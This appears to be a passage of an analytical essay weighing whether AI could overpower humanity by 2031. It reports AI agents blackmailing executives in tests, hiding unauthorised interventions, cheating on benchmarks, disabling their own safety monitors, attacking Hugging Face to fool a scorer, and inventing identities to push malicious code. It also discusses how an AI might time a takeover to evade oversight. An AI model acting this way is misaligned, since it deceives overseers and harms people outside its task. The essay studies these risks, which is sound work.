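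On present evidence, the first premise is realistically possible but not established. A probability below about one in ten is hard to defend, because it requires confidence either that progress will soon hit a bottleneck that METR looked for and did not find, or that AI able to do years of technical work will lack the other abilities it would need to threaten humanity. A probability above two in three requires trusting a short trend in software tasks to continue for another five years and assuming that the skills carry over to conflict with people. A well-informed person could reasonably choose almost any probability between these two, and somewhat under one half seems a fair central estimate.

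## Would such AI act against people?

An AI able to overpower humanity might never try to, but the argument's second premise would still be true if people used such an AI against humanity. It is harder to judge whether AI would act against people on its own, because that depends on what aims training gives to systems nobody has built yet. An "aim" here means an outcome that a system keeps bringing about in different situations and despite obstacles, and does not imply feelings or consciousness.

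### How training could produce the wrong aims

A language model starts as billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first adjust them until the model predicts text well, then give it tasks, score the results and adjust the numbers again so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. They do not write aims into the model, and because training selects for behaviour, any internal mechanism that produces the right behaviour survives, including one that would produce different behaviour in other circumstances. Similarly, an employer who sees only sales figures cannot tell an honest salesman from a dishonest one who sells as much.

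The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, describes two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the score rewards something close to, but not exactly, what the developers want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent (an AI program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The problem didn't show in its earlier scores, because going to that spot had always meant reaching the coin.

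Bengio and colleagues also report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit flaws in how they are scored, so greater capability doesn't guarantee better behavior.

A wrong aim is usually only a nuisance, but the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and, later, Nick Bostrom argued that it could become dangerous because very different aims make the same intermediate steps useful. A system that designs bridges and one that trades shares would both do better with more computing power, and neither can finish its work if somebody switches it off. If this idea, known as instrumental convergence, is right, an AI with an open-ended aim and the ability to plan far ahead would be dangerous whenever people were in its way.

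However, this only shows that power would be useful. More money would help almost anyone achieve their goals, yet most people never rob a bank. They have scruples, fear prison, or don't want anything that expensive. The disagreement is about whether powerful AI will have similar restraints.

### Yudkowsky and Soares and their critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would almost certainly kill everyone on Earth. They compare training with natural selection, which favoured our ancestors only for leaving descendants but produced people who use contraception and who like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners without calories. Nobody could have predicted this from the selection criterion alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be at least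 as strange, and they argue that a world with living people in it is rarely the best way to satisfy a strange preference. They also expect a sufficiently capable system to behave well until it is strong enough to win. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Vincent Conitzer, 2026) points out that the AI in the book's takeover story comes to think in something like a different language, which defeats safeguards that look for bad thoughts.

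Critics reply that the comparison with evolution understates how much control developers have. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023) that evolution could shape minds only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly towards the behaviour developers want. Developers can also copy a system, test it in thousands of situations and retrain it if it behaves badly. Results so far give this reply some support, since the AI systems that hundreds of millions of people use mostly do what users ask and refuse many dangerous requests. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that present systems have nothing to gain from rebellion because they would lose.

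A separate reply is that an AI need not pursue its aims without limit. An assistant asked to book a flight can stop once the flight is booked. An imperfect aim would lead to the end of humanity only if more were always better and the system preferred a risky attempt to get everything over a safe but smaller gain. Defenders of the strong version say that even a modest aim can justify endless precautions, since a machine can always make the booking slightly more secure. That is logically possible, but companies have strong reason to train against it, because few customers want an assistant that never finishes a task. However, companies also train systems to persist with difficult tasks, and persistence was a major cause of what went wrong in the summer of 2026.

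The weakest part of the strong version is its assumption about how large the errors will be. The agent that missed the coin learned a wrong aim, but one that was close to the intended aim and made sense given its training. If training errors are mostly of this kind, an AI's aims will probably resemble what people wanted, and the question is whether the remaining difference becomes lethal when a very powerful system acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares think it nearly always does, and others think it nearly never does, but both sides rely largely on analogy.

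Conitzer, who is not a sceptic about the danger, thinks researchers lack a clear framework for predicting what self-improving AI would do. At an event in October 2026, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing weak cybersecurity to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the participants were imagining different things. Some pictured a much stronger version of today's AI. Others pictured AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in terms people can follow, or AI whose thinking people could no more understand than a dog could understand the choice between moving to Japan and Turkey. Evidence from today's systems is quite useful for predicting what a stronger version of them would do, but perhaps of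 very little use for predicting what AI that nobody can understand would do.

### Experiments that set out to provoke misbehaviour

In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several developers into fictional companies, gave them access to email and let them discover that someone planned to replace them or that the company's plans conflicted with their assigned goals. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few alternatives, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

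A blackmail rate of 96% is alarming, but it is weak evidence about whether later systems would turn on people. Predecessors of such systems might well resort to blackmail when cornered. But a language model might also produce blackmail in a story so plainly arranged to lead there because it learned from human writing, which is full of such stories, even if later systems would never turn on people. The result does show that safety training had not already made this kind of behaviour impossible.

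In May 2026, Anthropic said that it had changed its training and that several later models never attempted blackmail in the original test. This is encouraging, but Anthropic warned that the models might have learned about the test beforehand and that the improvement did not guarantee safety elsewhere. The test could also miss rare behavior, since a model that attempted blackmail in 3% of such situations would still get through 100 runs without an attempt about one time in twenty.

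A follow-up study in the summer of 2026 moved from blackmail to quieter offences. It again used simulations, this time to test whether models would sabotage code, help to cover up fraud, manipulate ratings or encourage people to leak confidential information. In one research scenario, according to Exame, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without authorisation in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it altered files so that an experiment appeared to work although the model had never applied the treatment under test. The researchers cautioned that the results could not support a general safety ranking, because they had used only 20 runs per model and had chosen the scenarios expecting failures. The hidden interventions are still more informative than blackmail by a cornered model, because concealment would make a misaligned system hard to correct.

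Other tests measure how often models cheat on ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published CheatBench in October 2026. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that training can inadvertently teach models to evade monitors when evasion is the most efficient way to earn a reward. A tracker run by the security company Gray Swan shows a similarly wide spread, with rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

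Cheating on a task is very different from attacking humanity, and the two tests measure different things. But companies using broadly similar methods got very different results, which is evidence against the strong version, that training with present methods inevitably produces badly behaved AI, at least for systems like today's. This variation is less reassuring for the world as a whole, because several companies may have very powerful systems by 2031, and one badly trained system could be enough to threaten humanity.

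### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents misbehaved outside simulations, on another company's computers. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked.

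The agents were trying to pass a test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in information about the scorer or access to it, while 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. An AI system classified the agents, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. The agents had worked out answers within hours, days before the attack. They could have passed with those answers, but they expected a further check that OpenAI had not included.

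The investigators found no case where an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of its assignment. Many agents wrote that it was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent did refuse to take part, another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email a researcher under a pretext. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

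In the incident, 66 of the 100 agents showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and many worked to increase what the group could do without a clear idea of how that would help them. This is the sort of resource-gathering that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted in their arguments for instrumental convergence. There was less support for the prediction that agents would try to keep themselves running. Agents repeatedly agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their chance of success or end their run, because the results would help the others. When outside access stopped working, at least one agent assumed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. However, a group that sacrifices members for a shared goal isn't obviously safer than one that doesn't.

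The agents also put a great deal of work into falsifying the records of their own actions, but they did this to fool the scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to deceive people. However, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of that model. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it read, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

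Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot in an essay for her blog, Planned Obsolescence. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful for that. The evidence mostly favours the commenter's explanation, but Cotra could still be right that the attack was a major warning. A system that ignores other people's property to pass a test is a minor problem while it is weak. If it could overpower humanity, and someone gave it a hard enough task, the same disposition might be enough to make the second premise true.

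How far agents like these would go is therefore crucial, but the investigation did not cover it. OpenAI and METR agreed not to examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also excluded the further break-in at OpenAI, which continued after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

### The British test runs

Later that month the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in their combined 44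 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. The agents at Hugging Face had mostly tried to fool a machine, but this one lied repeatedly to people, which AISI had not seen in its tests before.

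Several facts make the runs less ominous. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but in others the agent went beyond the exercise even though it had the instructions it needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet say when the agent believed its surroundings were real and when it believed they were part of a fictional exercise. This matters a lot, because inventing identities to trick a maintainer it believed to be fictional would not be sinister.

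More cases followed in October. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that OpenAI could not yet explain why, in two coding jobs, its agents had disabled or weakened the tools meant to catch misbehaviour. Anthropic reported an odder case that month. According to Exame, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to create and run examples of how to use web pages, found a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip, which was classified as spam. Its instructions had prohibited several sensitive actions but not submitting forms. Sending the tip was reckless, but it is hard to see any hostility to people in it.

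### How far this should move a credence

To work out a likelihood ratio for this evidence, let $H$ be the claim that AI able to overpower humanity, if it exists by the end of 2031, would try on its own to take or keep control against people's will. Let $E$ be a piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

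The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a man has a credence of 5% in $H$ at the start of 2026, or odds of 1 to 19. He then reads about the Hugging Face attack and decides that such an event is three times as likely if later systems would turn on people as if they would not. His odds become 3 to 19, and his credence rises to 3/22, or about 14%. With a ratio of 1.1, it would rise only to about 5.5%.

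A ratio of 1.1 seems about right for the blackmail experiment, because the researchers built a situation in which blackmail was likely whether or not later systems would seek control. The Hugging Face attack deserves a higher ratio, since nobody designed it and the agents knew that they were exceeding their task. Three is near the upper end of what the facts support. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, given many of them impossible tasks and launched tens of thousands at once, so such a disaster was fairly likely even if no later system would seek control. A more cautious reader might choose 1.5, which would raise the 5% to about 7%.

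The man can't simply repeat the calculation for every incident, because the incidents aren't independent. If he gave a ratio of three to each of the Hugging Face attack, the British runs and the agents that weakened OpenAI's monitors, he would multiply his original odds by 27 and arrive at about 59%. That would be correct only if, assuming either hypothesis was true, learning of one incident did not make him expect the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both July incidents, and both arose from cybersecurity tasks that some agents could not solve or believed they could not solve, with protective filters switched off. The laboratories also train their models in similar ways, and after July everybody was looking for more cases.

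For each later incident, he should ask how much more probable it is if $H$ is true than if $H$ is false, *given what he already knows*. If that ratio is 1.2 for each of the other two, the combined ratio is $3 \times 1.2 \times 1.2 = 4.3$, and his credence ends at about 19%. The same applies within an incident. AISI says that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents", because most of them came from one sustained effort by a single agent. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one research model, and they were exchanging messages. Someone who treated each of the 700 agents as independent evidence with a ratio of three would pass 99.9% by the tenth.

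If an incident would raise a credence, its absence has to lower it, though people on both sides tend to break this rule. Suppose a serious incident in 2026 had a probability of 60% if $H$ is true and 20% if it is false, which gives the ratio of three. A year without one would then have had a ratio of 40 to 80, or one half, and the man's credence would have fallen from 5% to about 2.6%. Someone who holds that good behaviour is not reassuring, because a dangerous system would fake it, therefore cannot treat bad behaviour as evidence of danger. Likewise, someone who dismisses every incident as an artefact of testing cannot treat the absence of incidents as evidence of safety.

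### What present systems cannot do

Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI systems at the time did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. They wrote that loss of control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it access and opportunity. Agents consistently failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete key steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing identity checks. In the laboratory, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then lied about it, but models that behaved this way typically failed in basic ways or got caught.

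Part of this was out of date by the summer. The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked on joint projects for days and divided the work among hundreds of copies. The rest has held up better. People discovered both July incidents, Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access, and AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert. Neither incident was an attempt to take over anything, and the agents showed no sign that they could survive a determined effort to remove them.

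The limited capabilities of current systems are a good reason to doubt that a catastrophe is imminent, but they are little evidence of whether much stronger systems would act against people. The *International AI Safety Report* finds too little evidence to determine whether today's propensities will grow into a risk of losing control. It reports that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others consider extinction a plausible outcome.

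The developers' own ratings have the same limitation. In 2025, Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage human efforts in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. That rating was probably right, but it covered only one model, rested partly on what that model was unable to do, and came from the company that sells it. Outside reviewers have not accepted every such assessment. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. A developer that cannot explain why its agents weakened their own monitors also has little basis for rating their successors with confidence.

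### What would lower the credence

An explanation of the July attack would help most. The Decoder lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether specific training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the developer's remedies address the cause, and whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. If investigators traced the behaviour to rewards for persistence, and it did not recur in situations unlike the original after the developer changed those rewards, that would suggest an ordinary engineering fault. The attack's likelihood ratio would then look closer to one.

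Low rates of misbehaviour on new tests would be stronger evidence of safety than low rates on famous ones. Models now often recognise that they are being tested, so the most useful results would come from work that neither the developers nor the models had reason to think was a test. It would be especially reassuring if agents given impossible tasks said so and stopped, or reported other agents that were breaking the rules, since almost none did so in July. An agent that accepts correction even when that means failing its task shows the kind of restraint that a very powerful system would need.

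The strong version implies that AI systems will eventually stop behaving well as they become more capable. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker is weak evidence of the opposite, and the same pattern over several more generations, across all the leading developers, would be strong evidence. Even that would not show whether an AI too alien to understand would follow the pattern, and nobody is likely to have direct evidence about that before such an AI exists.

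If AI able to overpower humanity exists by the end of 2031, a probability of about 5% to 25% that it would try to take control on its own seems easiest to defend. A much lower estimate requires trusting every company with such an AI to remove a fault that developers cannot yet explain, in systems far stronger than any they have tested. An estimate above 50% requires accepting that training that narrowly misses its aim will usually prove lethal, and the evidence for that so far is mainly analogies.

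## Could machines kill or permanently overpower everyone?

An AI that was able to overpower humanity and acted against people could still fail. The third premise is that it succeeds because nobody stops it in time. Many people picture a robot army winning a war. Early versions of such weapons are already in use in Ukraine, which provides some evidence of what they can do.

### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

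In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots, for the first time in the war. Ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions along the front in the first three months of the year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. These machines have no crew, but they are not necessarily autonomous. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, found that people had steered the ground robots by remote control in a similar operation in December 2024.

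AI mostly takes over at the end of a drone attack. A pilot flies the drone near the target and locks on to it, and software then steers the drone even if jamming cuts the radio link. According to CSIS, this raises the hit rate of small attack drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one such attack near Borysivka, where jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. The third drone, a Bumblebee, lost contact with its pilots during its dive but still hit the warehouse they had chosen. Drones that people steer all the way to the target still cause most of the casualties.

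Some newer drones also find their own targets. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. CSIS had concluded that no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield independently found, selected and attacked its targets, but the Hornet seems to come very close. People still choose the area and the kind of target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to be needed for some time, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error and endanger civilians or its own side.

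Weapons like these are still a small part of the war. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the roughly two million it produced. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that UN-backed talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 with no binding limits on autonomous weapons, only an agreement to work on a possible accord until 2028.

### Who makes and repairs the robots

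Killing everyone with attack drones would take a very long time, because each drone normally destroys itself when it hits. If every drone killed one person, making enough to kill 8.2 billion people would take about 4,100 years at Ukraine's 2024 rate of production. At a hundred times that rate, it would still take 41 years, even if nobody shot back.

Most other robots are even less suited to the job. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in operation at the end of 2024, but most of them are mechanical arms bolted to a factory floor. Humanoid robots can walk, but companies sold only thousands of them in 2025.

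All these machines depend on people. Mechanics replace worn motors, engineers keep the power stations running, and chip factories need materials and equipment from suppliers in many countries. A robot army that killed these people would soon run short of electricity and spare parts. An AI that hijacked military drones wouldn't need to build its own, but somebody would still have to recharge and rearm them.

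An AI could try to get people to do this work through wages or threats. But if it can make millions of people work for it, it already has the power that the robot army was supposed to win. It could instead replace the workers with more robots, but that would require mines, refineries and factories that run almost without people. Nobody has built even one complete supply chain like that. Building all of them by the end of 2031 would require far faster change than Narayanan and Kapoor's history of slow adoption suggests, so a robot army is an unlikely route to extinction within five years. It would be more useful to an AI that had already taken control by other means and had decades to build it.

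### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined other methods in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all began as sceptics. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, so a single convincing scenario would have refuted it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

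The team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too numerous and scattered for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

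The team considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team judged that engineered pathogens could probably come closer than that to killing everyone. But an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, as many would during such a pandemic.

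Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, since people could move as far as the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would need to get them produced on an enormous industrial scale without international monitors stopping it.

In every scenario, the AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
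- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had collapsed.

The team concluded that an AI would fail without all four of these, but that somebody could plausibly create one that has them, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could kill everyone one day. He does not think such an uncertain danger justifies shutting down AI development, and instead recommends research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring of pandemics.

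The result is more persuasive because it came from sceptics, who expected to find no threat but could not exclude two of the three routes. But the study is about possibility and gives no probability or date. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises it as finding that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. That conclusion is sensible, but this method cannot establish it. A very capable AI might also find a method that three people did not think of, although humanity's size and dispersal would still be obstacles.

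The fourth requirement is probably the hardest to meet by 2031. An AI could persuade people to operate physical systems for it, so the second and third requirements partly overlap, but persuasion can't give it a power supply that keeps working after the engineers are dead.

### From a million deaths to extinction

Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between four levels of disaster. The highest is extinction, and the lowest is a disaster that kills a million people, which one attack or accident may be enough to cause. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people according to official counts, but no state collapsed because of it.

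A state collapses only if its police, food supply and government all fail faster than anyone can repair them, and neighbouring countries are unable to help. Most of Europe's kingdoms survived even the Black Death, which killed perhaps a third to a half of the continent's population. Modern cities might be more fragile because they depend on electricity and daily deliveries, but modern states can also respond far better.

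Permanent disempowerment can happen without mass death or the collapse of states, but it is harder to achieve than either because nobody, anywhere, must ever be able to reverse it. People who survive the collapse of a state can form another, as they have done many times, unless something permanently prevents them. A virus or a ruined harvest cannot do that, but an AI with lasting control over weapons and resources might.

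Extinction is harder still because a single surviving community may be enough to prevent it. Suppose that during a terrible pandemic 100 communities cut themselves off from the world, and that each has only a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others. The probability that all of them die is

$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.006,$$

or less than 1%, although each community will almost certainly die. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, warns against too much confidence in this hardiness, because some cataclysms in the distant past might have wiped out humans if they had happened today.

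The calculation also assumes that nothing hunts down the survivors. That is true of a disease, but an AI in control of the world could search for the surviving communities one by one, which would lower all their chances of survival together. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study from a group that campaigns on these risks, makes this its main point. It argues that once people have lost control, the AI does not need a sudden, perfect attack, because it can use conquered people's labour and take as long as it likes. Historical genocides, it adds, show that killing off a population has been possible even with simple technology.

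This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single operation. Most of the difficulty then comes earlier, because the AI must first gain permanent control. It also needs a reason to kill people who can no longer threaten it. The five-year claim requires only that humans permanently lose control by the end of 2031.

### Taking control without an army

Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, lists strategic reasoning, persuasion, the invention of new technology and hacking among the skills that would make a superhuman AI especially dangerous. He adds that an AI could become a major threat without surpassing people at everything. None of these skills requires a body. Similarly, a human dictator rules because officials, soldiers and banks carry out his orders, not because he is much stronger physically than other people.

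An AI could gain the same kind of power in small steps. A company might let it negotiate contracts and pay suppliers, and then a ministry might let it decide who receives benefits or which warnings the minister sees. With money, it could hire people who did not know whom they were working for. It could also persuade an owner or an official to approve actions it was not allowed to take alone. In the British test runs, the agent that pressured a software maintainer tried something similar on a small scale and failed.

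*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that such a process could end badly without any AI plotting against people. Governments and companies currently have to take some account of people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, that pressure disappears. Competition also pushes them to delegate to AI, since a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose customers to a faster one. In a January 2026 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the same researchers writes that disempowerment followed by extinction could happen quickly or gradually, and could be more likely than not.

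The main weakness of the argument is that people can take delegated authority back. A bank can freeze an account, and a government can cancel a contract. This becomes harder after the staff who knew how to do the work have left, or when the officials who would have to act depend on the AI for their information, but it is still far from permanently impossible. For a permanent and worldwide loss of control, all the major powers would have to lose the ability to take authority back, or one that had lost it would have to dominate the others. That seems unlikely by the end of 2031, though more likely than an all-robot economy, because it would use existing institutions and workers.

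### When people give the orders

An obedient AI could also threaten humanity if the person it obeyed wanted to harm or rule everyone else. Grace Huckins, who reports on AI for MIT Technology Review, gives this as her first answer to why an AI would kill people. In a version published by Halk TV as *Yapay zekâ gerçekten hepimizi mahvedebilir mi?*, she asks what Aum Shinrikyo might have done with a tool for making extremely deadly and contagious pathogens. Aum was the Japanese doomsday cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995. She adds that defenders have to prepare for every biological weapon they can imagine, while an attacker needs only one that works.

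Aum had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. It then used sarin, and its subway attack killed a little over a dozen people. If Aum failed for lack of skill, AI that supplies the skill could make the next such group far deadlier. But few groups want to kill everyone, including their own members and families, and those that do also need materials, access and enough secrecy to avoid arrest.

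Misuse makes some of RAND's requirements easier to meet, because a person can supply the objective and may already control the physical systems or know whom to persuade. But human attackers would still have to kill the last survivors after society had collapsed, which would be at least as hard for them as for an AI. Malicious use could therefore plausibly kill a million people, but it is much less likely to cause extinction.

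States could do more damage than cults. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists ways very powerful AI could turn human conflicts into large-scale violence. For example, AI monitoring might provoke a nuclear war, or new weapons and automated command might make a crisis less stable. A nuclear war could destroy many states even if nobody intended it to spread so far. According to RAND's analysis, even the largest nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the danger to humanity's future would depend on what happened to them afterwards.

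A seizure of power may be the more important case. The coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Machines that obey every order would remove that protection. Controlling a population also takes far fewer autonomous weapons than killing it, so these weapons are more relevant to disempowerment than to extinction. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues more broadly that AI could let a small group take power without the many helpers it once needed. The group's rule might also last longer than an ordinary dictatorship, which often weakens when the ruler dies or his allies desert him. But the regime would be an existential catastrophe only if it controlled or outlasted every other state.

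### The chances to stop it

Opponents of the third premise can grant all these dangers and say that people would have many chances to intervene. A takeover has many stages, and someone might notice any of them. If there are $n$ stages, and at each one people independently have a probability $q$ of stopping the AI, it succeeds with probability

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If an AI must get through ten stages and has a 30% chance of being stopped at each, it succeeds less than 3% of the time. People discovered and stopped the July attack on Hugging Face, which seems to support this objection.

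The usual reply is that a capable AI would wait to act until intervention could no longer work, behaving well and improving its position in the meantime. If it waited until the chance of being stopped at each of the ten stages was only 2%, it would get through them all about 82% of the time. Multiplying the original probabilities could also be badly misleading because the stages are not independent. For instance, an AI that has taken over the system for reporting problems has weakened the defence at every later stage.

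Waiting is also risky. Developers often replace their models, so a model that waits may be retrained or switched off before it is ready. A rival's AI may become stronger in the meantime. The waiting model also has to judge when it can win, with no experience of taking over and perhaps without knowing about every safeguard. These pressures might lead an AI to act too early. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so before they needed to, since they already had answers that would have passed their test.

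Less capable systems are therefore likely to cause trouble before one arrives that could win, and each failure gives people a warning. The warning helps only if developers remove the cause. If they merely train the next system until nobody catches it misbehaving, they may get one that hides its intentions better. Detection is also getting harder in some ways. Developers can read the reasoning an agent writes down while it works, but Huckins notes that OpenAI's newest agents do not reveal this reasoning as earlier models did. Developers can also use other AI agents as monitors, but then they have to trust the monitors, and hundreds of the agents in July cooperated with one another against the rules.

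The reply about waiting is weaker if people lose control gradually, because there is no single moment when an attacker reveals itself. People could intervene at any time during the process, but they might not, because each intervention would mean giving up something profitable or convenient, and nobody would know which decision to delegate was the last one they could still reverse.

If an AI able to overpower humanity exists within the five-year window and acts against people, it seems reasonable to give it about a 10% to 50% chance of success. Someone who expects early failures to alert defenders might choose 10%, while someone who expects the AI to time its attempt well might choose 50%. Nearly all of that probability should go to permanent disempowerment, and very little to extinction by the end of 2031. The range excludes a gradual handover of control, which does not depend on the first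 premise.

### Whether any realistic route exists

In September 2026, two MIT Technology Review journalists disagreed about these risks while answering subscribers' questions. In *AIは人類を滅ぼすのか？* (2026), the Japanese edition of their answers, Huckins calls it unlikely that AI will kill everyone. But she finds it unsettling how well the people who have warned of doom for years predicted AI's abilities and the difficulty of making it behave as intended. She says this is a good enough reason to take their darkest predictions seriously, though it doesn't mean those predictions will come true.

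Will Douglas Heaven, the magazine's senior editor for AI, answers the same question with a flat no. He accepts that AI could kill some people, perhaps through a swarm of agents attacking critical infrastructure, and he considers a new pathogen or an economic collapse that leads to war and famine possible but less likely. He regards scenarios in which everyone dies as apocalyptic fiction, unconnected to what the technology can do now or where it is going. He also worries that they distract people from more urgent problems with AI and the companies that make it, which may be a good reason to talk about them less but doesn't affect whether they could happen.

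Business Today summarises Heaven as denying that AI's present abilities give it any realistic route to killing or permanently overpowering everyone. That narrower claim is well supported, since no current system could meet RAND's four requirements. His remark about where the technology is going needs more support than he gives it. METR's measurements suggest that AI's abilities are changing quickly, and a person who cannot predict a much stronger chess player's moves can still expect to lose. But chess has fixed rules, and winning at it doesn't require maintaining machinery. Someone who expects an AI to win by a method nobody can foresee still has to explain how it would overcome the physical obstacles that RAND identified.

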